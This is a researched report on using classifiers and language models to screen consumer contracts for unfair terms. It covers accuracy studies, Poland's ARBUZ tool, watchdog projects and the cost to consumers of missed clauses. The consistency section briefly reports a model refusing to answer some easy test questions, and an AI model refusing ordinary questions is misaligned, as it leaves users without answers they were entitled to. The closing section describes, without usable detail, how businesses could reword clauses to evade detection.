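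BERT's results are harder to interpret because Braun and Matthes trained a separate version for each test set. The training data for the natural mix contained so few void clauses that this version learned to flag very little, and it missed almost three-quarters of the void clauses in its test set. Most of the models did better on the natural mix after training on the reduced set. The F1 of 0.35 is therefore poor partly because of the training, which an authority could correct, and not only because void clauses are rare.

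### Averages that hide the hard clauses

Even at the right base rate, a single score averages results for easy and hard clauses. Löffler, Martínez Freile and Rey Pizarro (2025) tested three groups of clauses separately in *Predicting potentially abusive clauses in Chilean terms of services*. They collected 50 Spanish-language contracts that companies use in Chile, and two legal experts marked 20.3% of the 5,209 clauses as potentially abusive, the Chilean counterpart of potentially unfair. This high share may be partly because the experts judged whole paragraphs, which are more likely than single sentences to contain a problem.

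The experts grouped the clauses by how Chilean law treats them. "Illegal" clauses contradict a specific written rule, for example by applying foreign law or moving disputes to a foreign court. "Dark" clauses appear on a statutory list, and the law presumes them abusive unless the provider proves otherwise. "Gray" clauses fall only under the general requirement of good faith, and the consumer has to prove them abusive.

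Löffler and colleagues then trained and tested a range of models on each group, mixed with the same fair clauses. Their main measure, macro-F1, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding abusive clauses and one for recognising fair ones. Fair clauses are plentiful and mostly easy, so the second score is always around 0.97 or 0.98 for the best models. Without it, the results look considerably weaker:

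| Group | Abusive clauses | Best macro-F1 | F1 for abusive clauses alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal | 603 | 0.89 | about 0.80 |
| Dark | 349 | 0.80 | about 0.63 |
| Gray | 377 | 0.79 | about 0.60 |

The paper also reports micro-F1 scores of up to 0.96, which here amounts to the share of clauses that a model sorted correctly. This measure is almost useless for rare clauses, because a program that flagged nothing would score about 0.92 on the dark and gray groups. XLM-RoBERTa, a large model, scored 0.93 on both groups, but its macro-F1 of 0.48 is exactly what a program gets by flagging nothing.

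Illegal clauses are the easiest to find, probably because they often name a foreign court or a foreign law. The models did about as badly on dark clauses as on gray ones, which is surprising because a lawyer can check a dark clause against a short list, while a gray one may require a long argument about good faith. Löffler and colleagues suggest that the models had too few dark clauses to learn from.

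Braun and Matthes found a similar mismatch in Germany. Their lawyers thought liability clauses were relatively easy to assess, because the German Civil Code expressly forbids businesses to exclude liability for negligently injuring someone. But in the test with fewer valid clauses, no model found more than a quarter of the void liability clauses. These clauses often combine several exclusions and exceptions in one sentence, which is hard to follow even when the rule is simple. An authority therefore can't assume the software will handle the obvious cases and leave only the difficult ones to lawyers.

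Rare types of clause are a further problem. In the Chilean collection, only ten clauses gave the provider an arbitrary right to end the service, and only ten let it change the price unilaterally. Of each ten, Löffler and colleagues used five for training and three for testing. They asked the models to name the type of each clause that experts had already marked as abusive. The fine-tuned model with the best average on dark clauses correctly named 86% of the clauses that limited liability but none of the three termination clauses.

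Three clauses are too few to measure the true rate, which could be well above zero. But the overall score doesn't show the problem, and a rare clause can still do a lot of harm. For instance, an unusual price clause in a large bank's contract may affect more people than a common clause in the contracts of a hundred small apps.

### Other languages and other laws

Most research uses English contracts, while authorities mainly deal with contracts in their own languages. Galassi, Lagioia and colleagues (2024), in *Unfair clause detection in terms of service across multiple languages*, tested whether each language needs its own set of expert labels. They collected the terms of 50 services in English, German, Italian and Polish, 200 documents in all. They then compared four ways of building a tool for each of the other three languages:

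1. Experts label contracts in the new language, and the team trains a new classifier on them.
2. Software matches each sentence with its English counterpart and copies the English label.
3. Software translates the labelled English contracts into the new language, and the team trains a classifier on the translations.
4. Software translates each new contract into English, and the existing English classifier checks it.

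The fourth method takes by far the least work because it needs no new labels and no new training. It also worked at least as well as the first. With Google Translate, F1 was 0.68 for German, compared with 0.64 for a classifier trained on German labels. For Italian it was 0.64 against 0.62, and for Polish 0.65 against 0.63. Only the German difference was statistically significant. But the method depends on good translation. With Apache Joshua, an older program, F1 fell to between 0.51 and 0.54.

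This is encouraging for small countries, but at least 68 of the 150 German, Italian and Polish documents were themselves translations from English, so translating them back was probably quite easy. A contract that a Polish bank's lawyers wrote in Polish would be a harder test. Local lawyers also change the substance of translated terms. Spotify's English terms made its privacy policy part of the agreement, which the team counted as potentially unfair, but the corresponding German sentence left the policy out.

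The four versions also fell under the same EU directive, so the study tested a change of language but not of law. There seems to be no published test of a tool trained under one legal system and used under another. The collections suggest that such a tool would lose accuracy. The Chilean experts labeled clauses gray if they let a provider change the contract with a month's notice. Under the EU directive, reasonable notice and the freedom to leave can make such a clause acceptable. A tool trained on the Chilean labels would flag these clauses in Europe, and one trained on European labels might not flag them in Chile.

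A language model that reads the law itself might avoid this problem, since a lawyer can give it the local statute. But models can interpret the same statute differently. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5, disagreed when they turned Article 3 of the Directive into formal logical rules, and *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) traces the disagreement to the words "not individually negotiated". GLM-5.1 required a term to meet either of two provisions, one on terms drafted in advance and one on the burden of proof, while Kimi-K2.5 required both. Under the Directive, a term drafted in advance always counts as non-negotiated if the consumer could not influence it, so Kimi-K2.5's stricter reading could wrongly exclude ordinary terms of service.

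### Whose judgment the labels record

All these scores measure agreement with experts, who do not always agree with each other.

In the German project, two lawyers first assessed a small set of clauses independently and agreed on 76% of them. They understood the clauses in the same way but disagreed about the law, often because it used vague terms such as "unreasonably long" payment deadlines. After discussing the differences, the team added agreed interpretations to its guidelines, along with a rule to choose the more consumer-friendly reading when in doubt. A single lawyer then labelled each remaining clause.

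Braun and Matthes say that this probably biased the labels in favour of consumers, and that some of the labels might not hold up in court. A tool that reproduced the labels perfectly would therefore flag much the same clauses as a consumer advocate. An authority could use it to find cases worth arguing, but should expect businesses to win some of them.

The CLAUDETTE annotators agreed more closely, but they applied detailed guidelines to a limited set of categories. Lawyers seem to disagree where the law is vague, and guidelines can hide this by settling the question in advance. The Chilean study has no measure of independent agreement because one expert labelled each contract, the other reviewed the labels, and they decided on the final version together.

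Experts also miss unlawful clauses. The Chilean annotators marked one clause as illegal under the country's insolvency law only because they happened to know that field. Löffler and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may have missed other unlawful clauses because they didn't know the relevant law. If a tool flagged one of those, the test would count it as a false alarm. Some of the false alarms in these studies could therefore be correct, though nobody has measured how many.

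Better labels are expensive. Collecting and labelling the German clauses cost about €110,000, or roughly €29 per clause, usually with one lawyer per clause. A second opinion on every clause would have added a large part of that sum again. The labels also reflect the law between 2021 and 2023, so a later court decision could make some of them wrong.

### Clauses that make no sense alone

A program that checks clauses one at a time can miss an exception elsewhere in the contract, as the Dropbox terms showed. Galassi and colleagues found that clauses on courts and governing law caused many false alarms, especially in contracts with different rules for different countries. For example, the terms of the games company Electronic Arts sent Korean customers to courts in Korea and American customers to courts in California. A single sentence from such terms may not show which customers it covers.

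Familiar phrases such as "at any time" also caused classifier errors in all three target languages, sometimes including the flagging of a clause that gave customers the right to delete their own content or end the contract.

Language models can follow wording much better, but GPT-3.5 still made mistakes of this kind in the German test. One clause sent disputes to the court where the seller was based, but only if the customer was a merchant. GPT-3.5 flagged it as forcing consumers to use a distant court. This reasoning would have been legally sound if the clause had applied to consumers. When Braun and Matthes told the model to act as a merchant's lawyer, it answered that the clause was probably valid.

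In another case, the model's explanation relied on old law. It stated that a business could not charge consumers for returning goods after they cancelled a purchase, which was generally true for purchases over €40 until 2014. But the clause told customers that they would not have to pay for returns. A case handler would notice the mismatch at once, but only after reading both the clause and the explanation.

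Current models can read an entire contract at once, which would solve some of these problems. But Löffler and colleagues point out that whether a gray clause is abusive may also depend on circumstances outside the document and on the arguments both sides make in court. The tests leave out both, so a high score shows only that a tool can imitate experts who judged the text alone.

### Tests of newer models

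The OpenAI models that Juttu and colleagues prompted are now well behind the best available. Newer models would probably do better, but no one seems to have published a test of the leading models of late 2026 on unfair terms. Badhe and Tiwari come closest, but they used the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge all their clauses and the stronger Gemini 4 Argon only to write the playbook.

Their results also need adjusting for the base rate. If Flash-Lite flagged fair clauses at the same rate across all 1,607 clauses from which the test came, its precision would fall from 69% to about 21% with the prompt alone, and from 82% to about 37% with the playbook. These estimates are pessimistic because the fair clauses in the test were unusually suspicious. If Flash-Lite correctly passed every fair clause outside the test, its precision would stay at the reported levels. The true figures probably lie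 in between, and only a test on whole contracts could establish them.

Another recent paper, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), includes the same number of clauses from this collection among many other tasks. It reports a micro-F1 of 0.499 (uncertainty range 0.449 to 0.544), so a new model is evidently not always a good screening tool.

A better model might remove many false alarms without missing more unfair clauses. All five models that Juttu and colleagues prompted found between 89% and 92% of the unfair clauses, but their false alarm rates ranged from 15% to 28%. Newer models were not always better, though, since o4-mini raised more false alarms than its predecessor, o3-mini.

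High scores for newer models would also need careful checking, because researchers released the CLAUDETTE contracts and their labels years ago and a model may have seen them during training. Braun and Matthes raise this concern about legal test sets in general. A test would be more convincing if it used contracts written after the model's training ended, with unpublished labels.

### Getting the same answer twice

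A model that answers a question correctly once may give a different answer the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four similar questions. Each question was put six times to 18 models, including the leading ones of late 2026.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models did this for only 86% of the groups on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, falling from 98% to 92%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% to 63%, partly because it refused to answer some questions.

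Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the questions were not legal ones. Results on text alone were better, with the nine highest-ranked models succeeding on 83% to 97% of the groups. But in about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of detecting what had changed. A similar error could easily occur with contracts, for example when a standard liability clause has one altered exception.

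About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it got right on only some attempts. An authority can detect changing answers by running the tool several times and comparing the verdicts. Repeated runs will not reveal errors the model makes every time, so a lawyer would have to find those by reading clauses that the tool had passed.

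Research on unfair terms has hardly looked at whether a tool flags the same clauses each time it runs. Löffler and colleagues ran their prompted models three times on each detection task, and the scores barely changed. The verdicts on individual clauses could still have changed, because a model may miss one clause in the first run and a different one in the second. The fine-tuned models' scores did vary. Three training runs of one model, DeBERTaV3, gave an average macro-F1 of 0.58 on dark clauses with a standard deviation of 0.18, so the quality of the finished tool depended heavily on chance.

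Small error rates add up over a long document. If a future model judged 98% of clauses correctly, it would still make about four mistakes in an average contract of 188 clauses. If those mistakes changed from run to run, two case handlers could screen the same contract and get different flags.

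## What have authorities and watchdog groups done with these tools?

Poland's consumer authority, UOKiK, has used software called ARBUZ to screen contracts for unfair terms since early 2023. It seems to be the only consumer authority that has publicly described using such software. Consumer groups and academics have tried similar tools in tests and surveys, usually with experts checking the results. Nobody seems to have published how many flagged clauses led to a case or a finding, so most claims about the benefits come from the people who built or bought the tools.

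### How UOKiK got ARBUZ

Piotr Adamczewski, a director at UOKiK, describes the project in *The use of AI in the public and private sectors* (IGF, 2022), the transcript of a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. The office began by asking outside experts what it could do with the data it already had. Workshops with academics and businesses produced five possible projects, including an automatic register of complaints and a tool for detecting bid rigging in public tenders.

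UOKiK decided to attempt only one of these and chose unfair terms, because its data on them were the best it had and similar software was already on the market. Adamczewski also said that checking contract terms was the most time-consuming kind of work for an office like his, yet "not so challenging" for its staff. It is surprising that staff found the work easy, given how often the two lawyers in the German project disagreed. It makes more sense if much of the work is recognising terms that a court has already prohibited in another company's contract.

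The office spent most of its own effort on the data. UOKiK had about 10,000 clauses already known to be unfair, and at the busiest point 50 employees were working through them by hand. For each clause, they marked which words were unfair and which were acceptable, and recorded the business sector and why the clause was unfair. Adamczewski put the total at thousands of hours.

In autumn 2021 UOKiK opened a competition to build the tool. Until then it had usually acted on complaints, according to *UOKiK harnesses AI to counter proscribed contract clauses*, a note from the time by the law firm GESSEL. The office hoped software would let it search companies' websites for unfair terms before anyone complained.

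Competitors received part of the data and had 30 days to build a prototype. A jury of two UOKiK representatives and two outside experts compared the prototypes' accuracy and did not consider price. Poland's National Information Processing Institute (OPI PIB) reports that five projects won cash prizes in the first round. The institute won the second round and the contract to build ARBUZ. None of the losers appealed, which Adamczewski thought unusual for a public contract.

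The project ran from 18 January to 31 December 2022 and cost 1.45 million zloty, with EU co-funding, according to OPI PIB's *Artificial Intelligence detects illegal clauses in agreements*. That is about 0.8% of what UOKiK spent in 2025. The project cost probably leaves out the hours UOKiK's staff spent on the data. At the German project's rate of €29 per clause, 10,000 clauses would have cost about €290,000, nearly as much as the software. UOKiK probably paid less than that, because its staff only had to sort clauses already known to be unfair. Still, an authority that budgets only for the software could easily underestimate the total cost by a third or more.

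### What ARBUZ does and what officials decide

ARBUZ covers every step from finding a contract to drafting a letter about it. For example, the terms on a gym's website might include the (invented) clause "The club never refunds fees, whatever the reason".

A crawler, a program that searches websites automatically, may find the gym's terms and copy them into ARBUZ, or an official may upload them. If a consumer has sent in a paper contract, staff scan it and the software converts the image into text.

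ARBUZ then looks for passages that resemble known unfair terms. OPI PIB says the system combines search methods with transformer models, the type of neural network behind BERT and today's chatbots. Adamczewski's description matches the embedding method, so ARBUZ could recognise the gym's clause even if the stored examples were worded differently. Because UOKiK's staff recorded a reason for every stored example, ARBUZ can also show the official why the clause may be unfair.

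If the official agrees, ARBUZ drafts a letter to the gym, normally one of UOKiK's informal "soft calls". The stored reason saves the official from writing the argument again, but it could be wrong for this contract. For example, a stored reason about a total ban on refunds would make little sense if the gym promised refunds in the next paragraph to members who move away or fall ill.

Officials decide whether a flag is right and whether the office should act on it. Only some of them can confirm a flag in the system, using what Adamczewski called "special keys". He said this is because confirmations change the database, which might soon become unusable if all 50 people who worked with the tool could confirm flags. One official's mistake could then produce false alarms in many other contracts, because ARBUZ would look for similar clauses.

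Adamczewski said the tool could even generate "the decision of the office" after confirmation, but a finding still requires formal proceedings. Software drafting probably saves the most time on soft calls, because they don't require such proceedings.

It is hard to tell from UOKiK's own accounts how accurate ARBUZ is. The jury's ranking shows which prototype did best, but not how many unfair clauses it missed. Neither Adamczewski's talk nor the slides UOKiK presented to other authorities in 2025 give ARBUZ's precision or recall. A score on UOKiK's database, which consists largely of unfair clauses, would also need adjusting because such clauses are less common in actual contracts. Outsiders cannot easily test ARBUZ themselves. When an audience member asked about making it open source, Adamczewski answered "not yet" and called it a legal challenge.

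### Upkeep and results since 2023

ARBUZ still needed human work once it was in use. In the presentation *Deploying AI-based tools*, UOKiK lawyers Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran (2025) named two main challenges of the implementation phase. Staff had to keep training and supervising the tool, and maintaining and updating it took significant time and effort. They also advised other authorities to have someone with relevant professional knowledge verify the results.

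This work is needed partly because the law changes, so staff must be able to correct old entries as well as add new ones. Good new examples are also scarce. The entries in Poland's register come from contracts that are now about a decade old or older, and new findings arrive slowly. In 2025 UOKiK issued two decisions imposing 18 fines on Energia dla Pokoleń and Sunday Polska over unfair terms. If each fine concerned a different term, they would add 18 examples to a database of 10,000. Most new examples probably come from flags that officials have confirmed but no court has reviewed.

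A court ruling can also change how much a match matters. According to a law firm's note published by Chambers, apparently in late 2023, a Court of Justice judgment from that September means a term can now be invalid simply because it is equivalent to an entry on the register. The firm expected officials to judge flagged clauses more mechanically, with less attention to the contract as a whole than before. Similar wording would still be only evidence that two terms are equivalent.

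The same note reported no significant increase in unfair-terms cases in the tool's first months but added that new cases might be pending. UOKiK's report for 2025 does not show how many of that year's 16 new proceedings began with an ARBUZ flag. The office was still using the tool that year, when Derszniak, a UOKiK official, told a UN conference that it helped to "pre-analyze contract templates".

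UOKiK has moved on to dark patterns, which are website designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make. In March 2026 it was still developing a tool to detect them (UOKiK, 2026). Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran reported that in early tests with a chatbot, people had to correct its mistaken observations. Even without such mistakes, nobody can tell from a website's code whether a message such as "18 users have purchased this product" is true.

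### Interest from Brussels and tools elsewhere

OPI PIB (2025) announced that the European Commission was evaluating whether ARBUZ could work elsewhere in the EU. The institute's head, Jarosław Protasiewicz, said that a first round of talks had taken place in Brussels, and OPI PIB described the discussions as preliminary. The Commission's interest is only weak evidence that the tool works well.

Adapting ARBUZ for another member state would also require examples and legal reasons from that country, not just translation. The Directive applies throughout the EU, but ARBUZ learned from terms in Polish contracts, and its stored reasons rest on Polish law. Few countries have anything like Poland's register to start from, so an authority elsewhere might have to pay for labelling on at least the scale of the German project.

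IGF's *AI technology a source of empowerment in consumer protection* (2023), a report on a later session of the same forum, describes other authorities' software but does not present any of it as a tool for finding unfair terms. Australia's competition and consumer commission was working on software to process the web forms that people send in and to detect manipulative website design. South Korea had a surveillance system for consumer injuries. The Commission ran an online laboratory where case handlers from national authorities could collect evidence, and in 2022 it used a price-tracking tool to check Black Friday discounts. The British example concerned cartels. The Chilean work by Löffler and colleagues was academic research, and there seems to be no public record of Chile's consumer authority using the results.

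### Watchdog groups and archives

The best-known test by a watchdog group was in June 2018, about a month after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, supported the CLAUDETTE researchers in assessing the privacy policies of 14 services, including Google, Amazon, Netflix and Uber. A crawler checked the policies daily, and the software compared them with a "gold standard" that the researchers derived from the GDPR.

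None of the 14 policies fully met the standard. Of their 3,658 sentences, 1,240 (34%) were potentially problematic or gave too little information, and 401 (11%) used unclear language.

These numbers are much better evidence about the policies than about the software, because the researchers had trained it on the same 14 policies and checked all its results by hand. The project's website displayed the human annotations. BEUC said the project covered only 14 services because of the manual checking, and that many more policies would need manual analysis before computers could do the job alone. BEUC was open about all of this, but anyone who read only the headline could easily have thought that a program had found the 1,240 sentences by itself.

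The task also differed from screening for unfair terms. The GDPR requires a company to tell people certain things, such as why it processes their data and how they can complain. A tool that checks for these disclosures must detect when one is missing, but a program that scores one sentence at a time has no sentence to flag.

BEUC later helped fund a broader survey of terms of service. In *AI in Search of Unfairness in Consumer Contracts*, Lagioia, Jabłonowska and colleagues (2022) compared the terms that businesses use in different digital markets. They focused on the same five categories as Ruggeri and colleagues, such as limits on liability and unilateral changes. They argue that such comparisons can help consumer organisations and lawyers understand how online businesses behave. They also argue that EU lawmakers have paid too little attention to technology that works for consumers.

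That seems right, since an authority that knew which sectors used a certain clause most often could start with those sectors. But the survey used the CLAUDETTE project's expert-labelled dataset, so it is better evidence for the value of labelled contracts than of automatic flags.

Some researchers have also contacted the companies. For *On the privacy of mental health apps*, a team ran CLAUDETTE on the apps' privacy policies to look for potentially unfair clauses, then emailed each company or developer a report and asked whether it had fixed the problems within 30 days. This is similar to UOKiK's soft calls. The reports also covered security flaws and other privacy problems, so a company might have improved its app without changing any clauses. In Germany, researchers built a web-based screening tool with two consumer organisations, whose experts tested a prototype on set tasks rather than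 in routine work.

Volunteer projects do related work with less automation. Terms of Service; Didn't Read (ToS;DR) publishes short summaries of clauses and grades services from A to E. The grades reflect how well the volunteers think a service treats its users, so even a lawful term can lower a grade. Open Terms Archive stores successive versions of companies' terms so anyone can see what has changed. It does not assess whether the changes are fair, but it could supply the dated copies an authority needs.

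The Commission has its own such archive for the largest platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) retrieved 480 documents covering 31 services from it in July 2026. Meta AI had one document and TikTok Shop had 47. A program that fetched a single page called "terms of service" could therefore miss most of a service's rules.

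Ranucci and colleagues studied how platforms' rules fit the categories in which platforms must report their content moderation. Their study doesn't cover unfair terms, but it shows how much easier it is to process many documents than to classify them well. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to sort passages from 447 of the documents, and it assigned 6,225 categories. In a sample of 75 passages, a human annotator agreed with only 30% of the model's main categories. The annotator was one of the researchers and had no formal legal training, so some of the disagreements may not have been model errors. Ranucci and colleagues treat the model's output as exploratory for this reason.

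### The evidence for benefits

People who build or buy screening tools expect several benefits from them, but none seems to have been measured in an authority's own work.

| Benefit | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | ARBUZ has a crawler that can find contracts before anyone complains | Function reported, no public count of contracts screened |
| Speed | OPI PIB says that ARBUZ gives staff more time for other work | Reported by the builder, without figures |
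| Tracking changes | The crawler in the BEUC test monitored privacy policies daily | Function reported, no results published |
| Choice of targets | Lagioia and colleagues compared terms across digital markets | Demonstrated in research, expected in enforcement |
| Firms revising their terms in advance | GESSEL passed on a report that companies had ordered reviews | Second-hand report from 2021 |

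The accuracy tests give a rough idea of how much reading a tool could save. A case handler who read only the clauses flagged by the BERT classifier that Juttu and colleagues tested would have about a fifth as much to read, but would miss about one in ten of the unfair clauses. In practice the saving would be smaller, since the handler would often need to read the surrounding text to judge a flagged clause.

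Finding suspect clauses faster does not automatically lead to more decisions, because somebody still has to assess whether each clause is lawful, hear the business and write a decision that will survive an appeal. If UOKiK's lawyers can complete only a few unfair-terms cases a year, a tool that finds ten times as many suspect clauses will mostly lengthen the queue. It could help them pick better cases, but only if they also know how many customers each contract covers and how much money is at stake, which ARBUZ can't extract from the text.

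Soft calls are a more promising way to use a large number of flags. UOKiK has some evidence that they work against late payment of business invoices. It sent 177 such letters in 2025, and it reports that more than 90% of the businesses that receive them explain themselves and about half pay more promptly. The results could be better for unfair terms, since deleting a clause is easier than finding the cash to pay suppliers, or worse, since a company may remove the clause UOKiK quoted and keep a similar one elsewhere in the contract. A tool that checked the contract again after a few months would help detect this and would produce the figures on unfair terms that are now lacking.

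If companies revise their terms in advance, a single announcement could improve thousands of contracts without any cases, but the evidence that they do so is thin. In 2021 GESSEL wrote that many companies had "apparently" asked their lawyers to review their consumer terms after hearing of UOKiK's plans. Nobody had built ARBUZ yet, so any effect came from the prospect of a tool and not from its flags. GESSEL was also offering such reviews to clients, and the Chambers note advised businesses to check their terms before the tool did.

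Researchers could test this claim using archives of old terms. They could count the clauses in Polish contracts that match entries in the register, before and after the announcement, and compare the change with that in a country where no authority had announced a tool. If the Polish contracts improved much more, advance revision would be a real benefit, probably larger than ARBUZ's direct effect on individual contracts. If they did not, the reviews that GESSEL described may have changed very little.

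Authorities could publish simpler figures straight away. The *Checklist for consumer protection agencies deploying Artificial Intelligence*, which UOKiK drafted with El Salvador's consumer authority for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, recommends reviewing a tool's performance every three months. It suggests measuring accuracy, speed and user satisfaction, and regularly telling the public how many cases the tool has helped to review or how much time it has saved.

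This is good advice, but a count of cases reviewed would not show how many flags were right. To show that, an authority would have to publish how many flags its officials examined, how many they confirmed, and how many then led to a changed contract or a finding. At the 2022 forum, an audience member asked Adamczewski which indicators UOKiK would use to evaluate ARBUZ after its launch. The sound cut out before he got to that part of the question, and no such figures seem to have been published since.

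## What does a missed unfair clause cost, and whom?

An unfair clause that a tool misses stays in the contract. The clause doesn't bind consumers, but most of them don't know that. They look at the contract after something has gone wrong, believe what they read, and give up money that the business owes them.

### What people do when they read a void clause

The best evidence comes from American leases. Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, asked 397 people in Massachusetts to imagine renting a flat in Boston. Each read and signed one of three leases, which were identical except that one made the landlord liable for negligence, one excluded that liability, and one didn't mention it. Massachusetts law makes the exclusion void.

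The participants then learned that, two months after they reported a leak, rain had come through the roof and damaged a television, which would cost $200 to repair. The landlord was liable under all three leases. In a second experiment, 105 people read the same leases and story and had to work out whether the landlord had to pay. They could use any source, and they earned $2 for a correct answer.

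| | Clause accepts liability | No clause | Void clause excludes liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay for the repair themselves (397 people) | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| Would contact the landlord (397 people) | 71% | 48% | 42% |
| Thought the landlord was liable (105 people) | 89% | 72% | 32% |
| Searched online for the answer (105 people) | 66% | 91% | 57% |

Furth-Matzkin stresses the gap between 2% and 23%. For a missed clause, the middle column is the better comparison because an authority that strikes out an unfair clause usually puts nothing in its place. That comparison gives a gap of only seven points, which could be due to chance with fewer than 130 people in each group.

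The effect appears bigger in the second experiment, where the void clause cut the share of correct answers from 72% to 32% and made people less likely to look up the law. Searching helped, but only 52% of those who searched after reading the void clause got the answer right, compared with 6% of those who didn't search.

People also defer to the contract when the seller has lied to them. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) described a car buyer whose dealer promised a loan without fees, but whose contract, which he signed unread, charged $2.99 for every payment. Of 57 lay people, 84% expected a court to make him pay, as did 51% of a group of law students and graduates from Harvard and Yale. Of 100 other people asked what they would do in a similar situation, 73% said they would simply pay if the contract mentioned the fee, compared with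 15% if it didn't. This is fraud rather than an unfair term, but again a written clause deterred people from pursuing a claim.

Many consumers seem unable to spot unfair clauses themselves. Löffler and colleagues cite a survey by Chile's consumer authority, SERNAC, in which over half of consumers could not identify potentially abusive clauses and a third did not know such clauses existed.

All of these experiments measured what people said they would do about imaginary problems. Tenants also take more interest in a lease than most people do in an app's terms. In an earlier survey by Furth-Matzkin, 51% of tenants who had a problem with their rental looked at the lease because of it, and the share of people who check terms of service when they have a problem may well be lower.

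A rough formula for the yearly loss from one clause is:

loss = customers × share with a claim × share who read the clause × extra share who give up × value of the claim

Suppose a business has a million customers, 2% of them have a €200 claim each year, and half of those read the clause. If the clause makes an extra 7% of these readers give up their claims, as in the lease experiment, customers lose €140,000 a year. If it makes an extra 58% give up, as in the car loan experiment, they lose €1.16 million. The business keeps the money, which gives it an advantage over competitors that pay such claims.

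### When nobody would have read the contract

Without automated screening, most of the contracts an authority could check would go unread by both its staff and customers. Furth-Matzkin cites a study in which only one or two of every thousand software buyers looked at the licence before buying.

If the tool misses a clause in one of these contracts, customers still lose money, but no more than they would have lost without the tool. Even a mediocre tool is an improvement here, provided nobody treats an unflagged clause as approved.

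### When the tool replaces a reader

A missed clause does new harm if a lawyer who would have read the whole contract now reads only the flagged clauses. The BERT classifier from the accuracy tests misses about 11% of unfair clauses, or roughly two of the 21 in an average contract. A careful lawyer might have found those two, but lawyers overlook clauses too, and nobody seems to have measured how many they would catch in the same contracts.

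In the time it takes to read all 188 clauses of one contract, a case handler could instead read the flags from five. Those flags would include about 93 unfair clauses and miss about 11, whereas a perfect reader of the single contract would find 21. Screening probably helps consumers as a whole, to the detriment of the customers whose contract would otherwise have been read in full.

However, this calculation gives equal weight to trivial and ruinous clauses, and missing the worst one could easily matter more than finding seventy others.

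The trade-off is much worse for someone with a single contract to check. Suppose a consumer helpline runs a tool over a caller's contract, the tool fails to flag the unfair clause the business is relying on, and the helpline advises the caller to pay. The caller loses a good claim, and no other customer benefits.

### When a clean result becomes public

A missed clause can do the most harm if somebody publishes the screening result. If a company ran its terms through BERT, repaired every flagged clause and advertised the contract as free of unfair terms, about two unfair clauses would remain on average. If each unfair clause had the same independent chance of being missed, the advertisement would be true for only about 9% of such contracts.

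An average contract is likely to contain a couple of unfair clauses that BERT missed. This is easy to overlook because about 98.5% of the clauses that BERT passes are fair, but an average contract has about 150 of them.

Nobody seems to have tested how consumers react when a screening tool finds no unfair clauses. The lease experiments suggest that such a result could harm them if it is wrong, since some participants got out of the void clause only by searching online. If they had found a page listing the lease as free of unfair terms, more of them would probably have given up. The business could also quote the page when it rejects a complaint. A court could still find the clause unfair, but most disputes never reach court.

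A missed clause may also harm the business. If the business relies in good faith on a screening that found nothing unfair and keeps the clause, it can later face a fine and claims from its customers.

Chile has had an official seal of this kind for financial contracts, the "Sello SERNAC", which *Mecanismos de control de cláusulas abusivas y sello sernac* (2014) discusses as one of the country's controls on abusive clauses. The seal depended on a review by the authority, not on software, and is a precedent for the idea but not evidence of its effect. A tool can also reassure people without a seal. For example, a visitor to CLAUDETTE's website could easily assume that every sentence not in bold is fine.

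### Where the misses gather

Tools miss some kinds of unfair clause far more often than others, so an average recall of 89% doesn't mean that every customer runs the same 11% risk.

A classifier has fewer examples to learn from when a type of unfair clause is rare. In the 100 contracts that Ruggeri and colleagues studied, termination rights and limits on liability made up more than half of the unfair clauses in their five categories, while arbitration clauses appeared in only 43 contracts. The Chilean model that correctly named 86% of liability clauses did so for only 21% of clauses that made customers bear the consequences of the provider's own errors. There were just 11 of these, and naming a clause's type is a different task from flagging it, but the result suggests that the model had learned little about them.

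New business models cause a similar problem. Poland's register of pre-2016 cases is unlikely to contain a clause that lets a carmaker switch off heated seats when a subscription lapses. A tool that relies on old findings may miss such a clause while it is spreading, when it would be easiest to stop.

Customers who use smaller languages are also more exposed to missed clauses. The EU has 24 official languages, but the labelled collections of consumer terms that Braun and Matthes describe, including their own, cover only English, German, Italian and Polish. A Latvian or Maltese authority would probably have to translate contracts into English before screening them. Galassi and colleagues tested this method only on German, Italian and Polish.

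Some clauses are unfair only in combination. Suppose a subscription renews for a year unless the customer cancels in its final week, customers must cancel by telephone, and the line is open only on Mondays from nine to ten. Each clause looks fairly ordinary, but together they leave the customer one hour a year to cancel. Löffler and colleagues say that gray clauses usually have to be read together with other parts of the contract, so a program that scores one clause at a time will tend to miss them.

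Businesses also copy each other's contracts. *Leases as Forms* examines about 170,000 leases from Philadelphia eviction cases between 2005 and 2019. Unenforceable terms were very common, and landlords increasingly used shared forms that were generally worse for tenants. If a tool misses a clause in a shared form, it will probably miss it in every copy, whereas a group of human readers would probably catch it in at least one. Once somebody finds the clause, though, the tool can search for all the copies.

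### Rewording a clause to avoid a flag

Businesses can also cause misses deliberately, because screening gives them a reason to word unfair clauses so that they pass. Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, and found that small changes to a clause could sharply reduce detection by a model of the time. *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (2025) also describes these classifiers as highly sensitive to phrasing, but it relies on the same experiment.

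That experiment inserted extra words into clauses. It did not test whether a lawyer could redraft a clause in natural language to avoid the flag while keeping its effect, which is what a business would want. With older tools, a lawyer probably could. Löffler and colleagues note that synonyms or a different grammatical structure can make a familiar type of clause unrecognisable. A current language model should depend much less on set phrases, but there seems to be no published test of that either.

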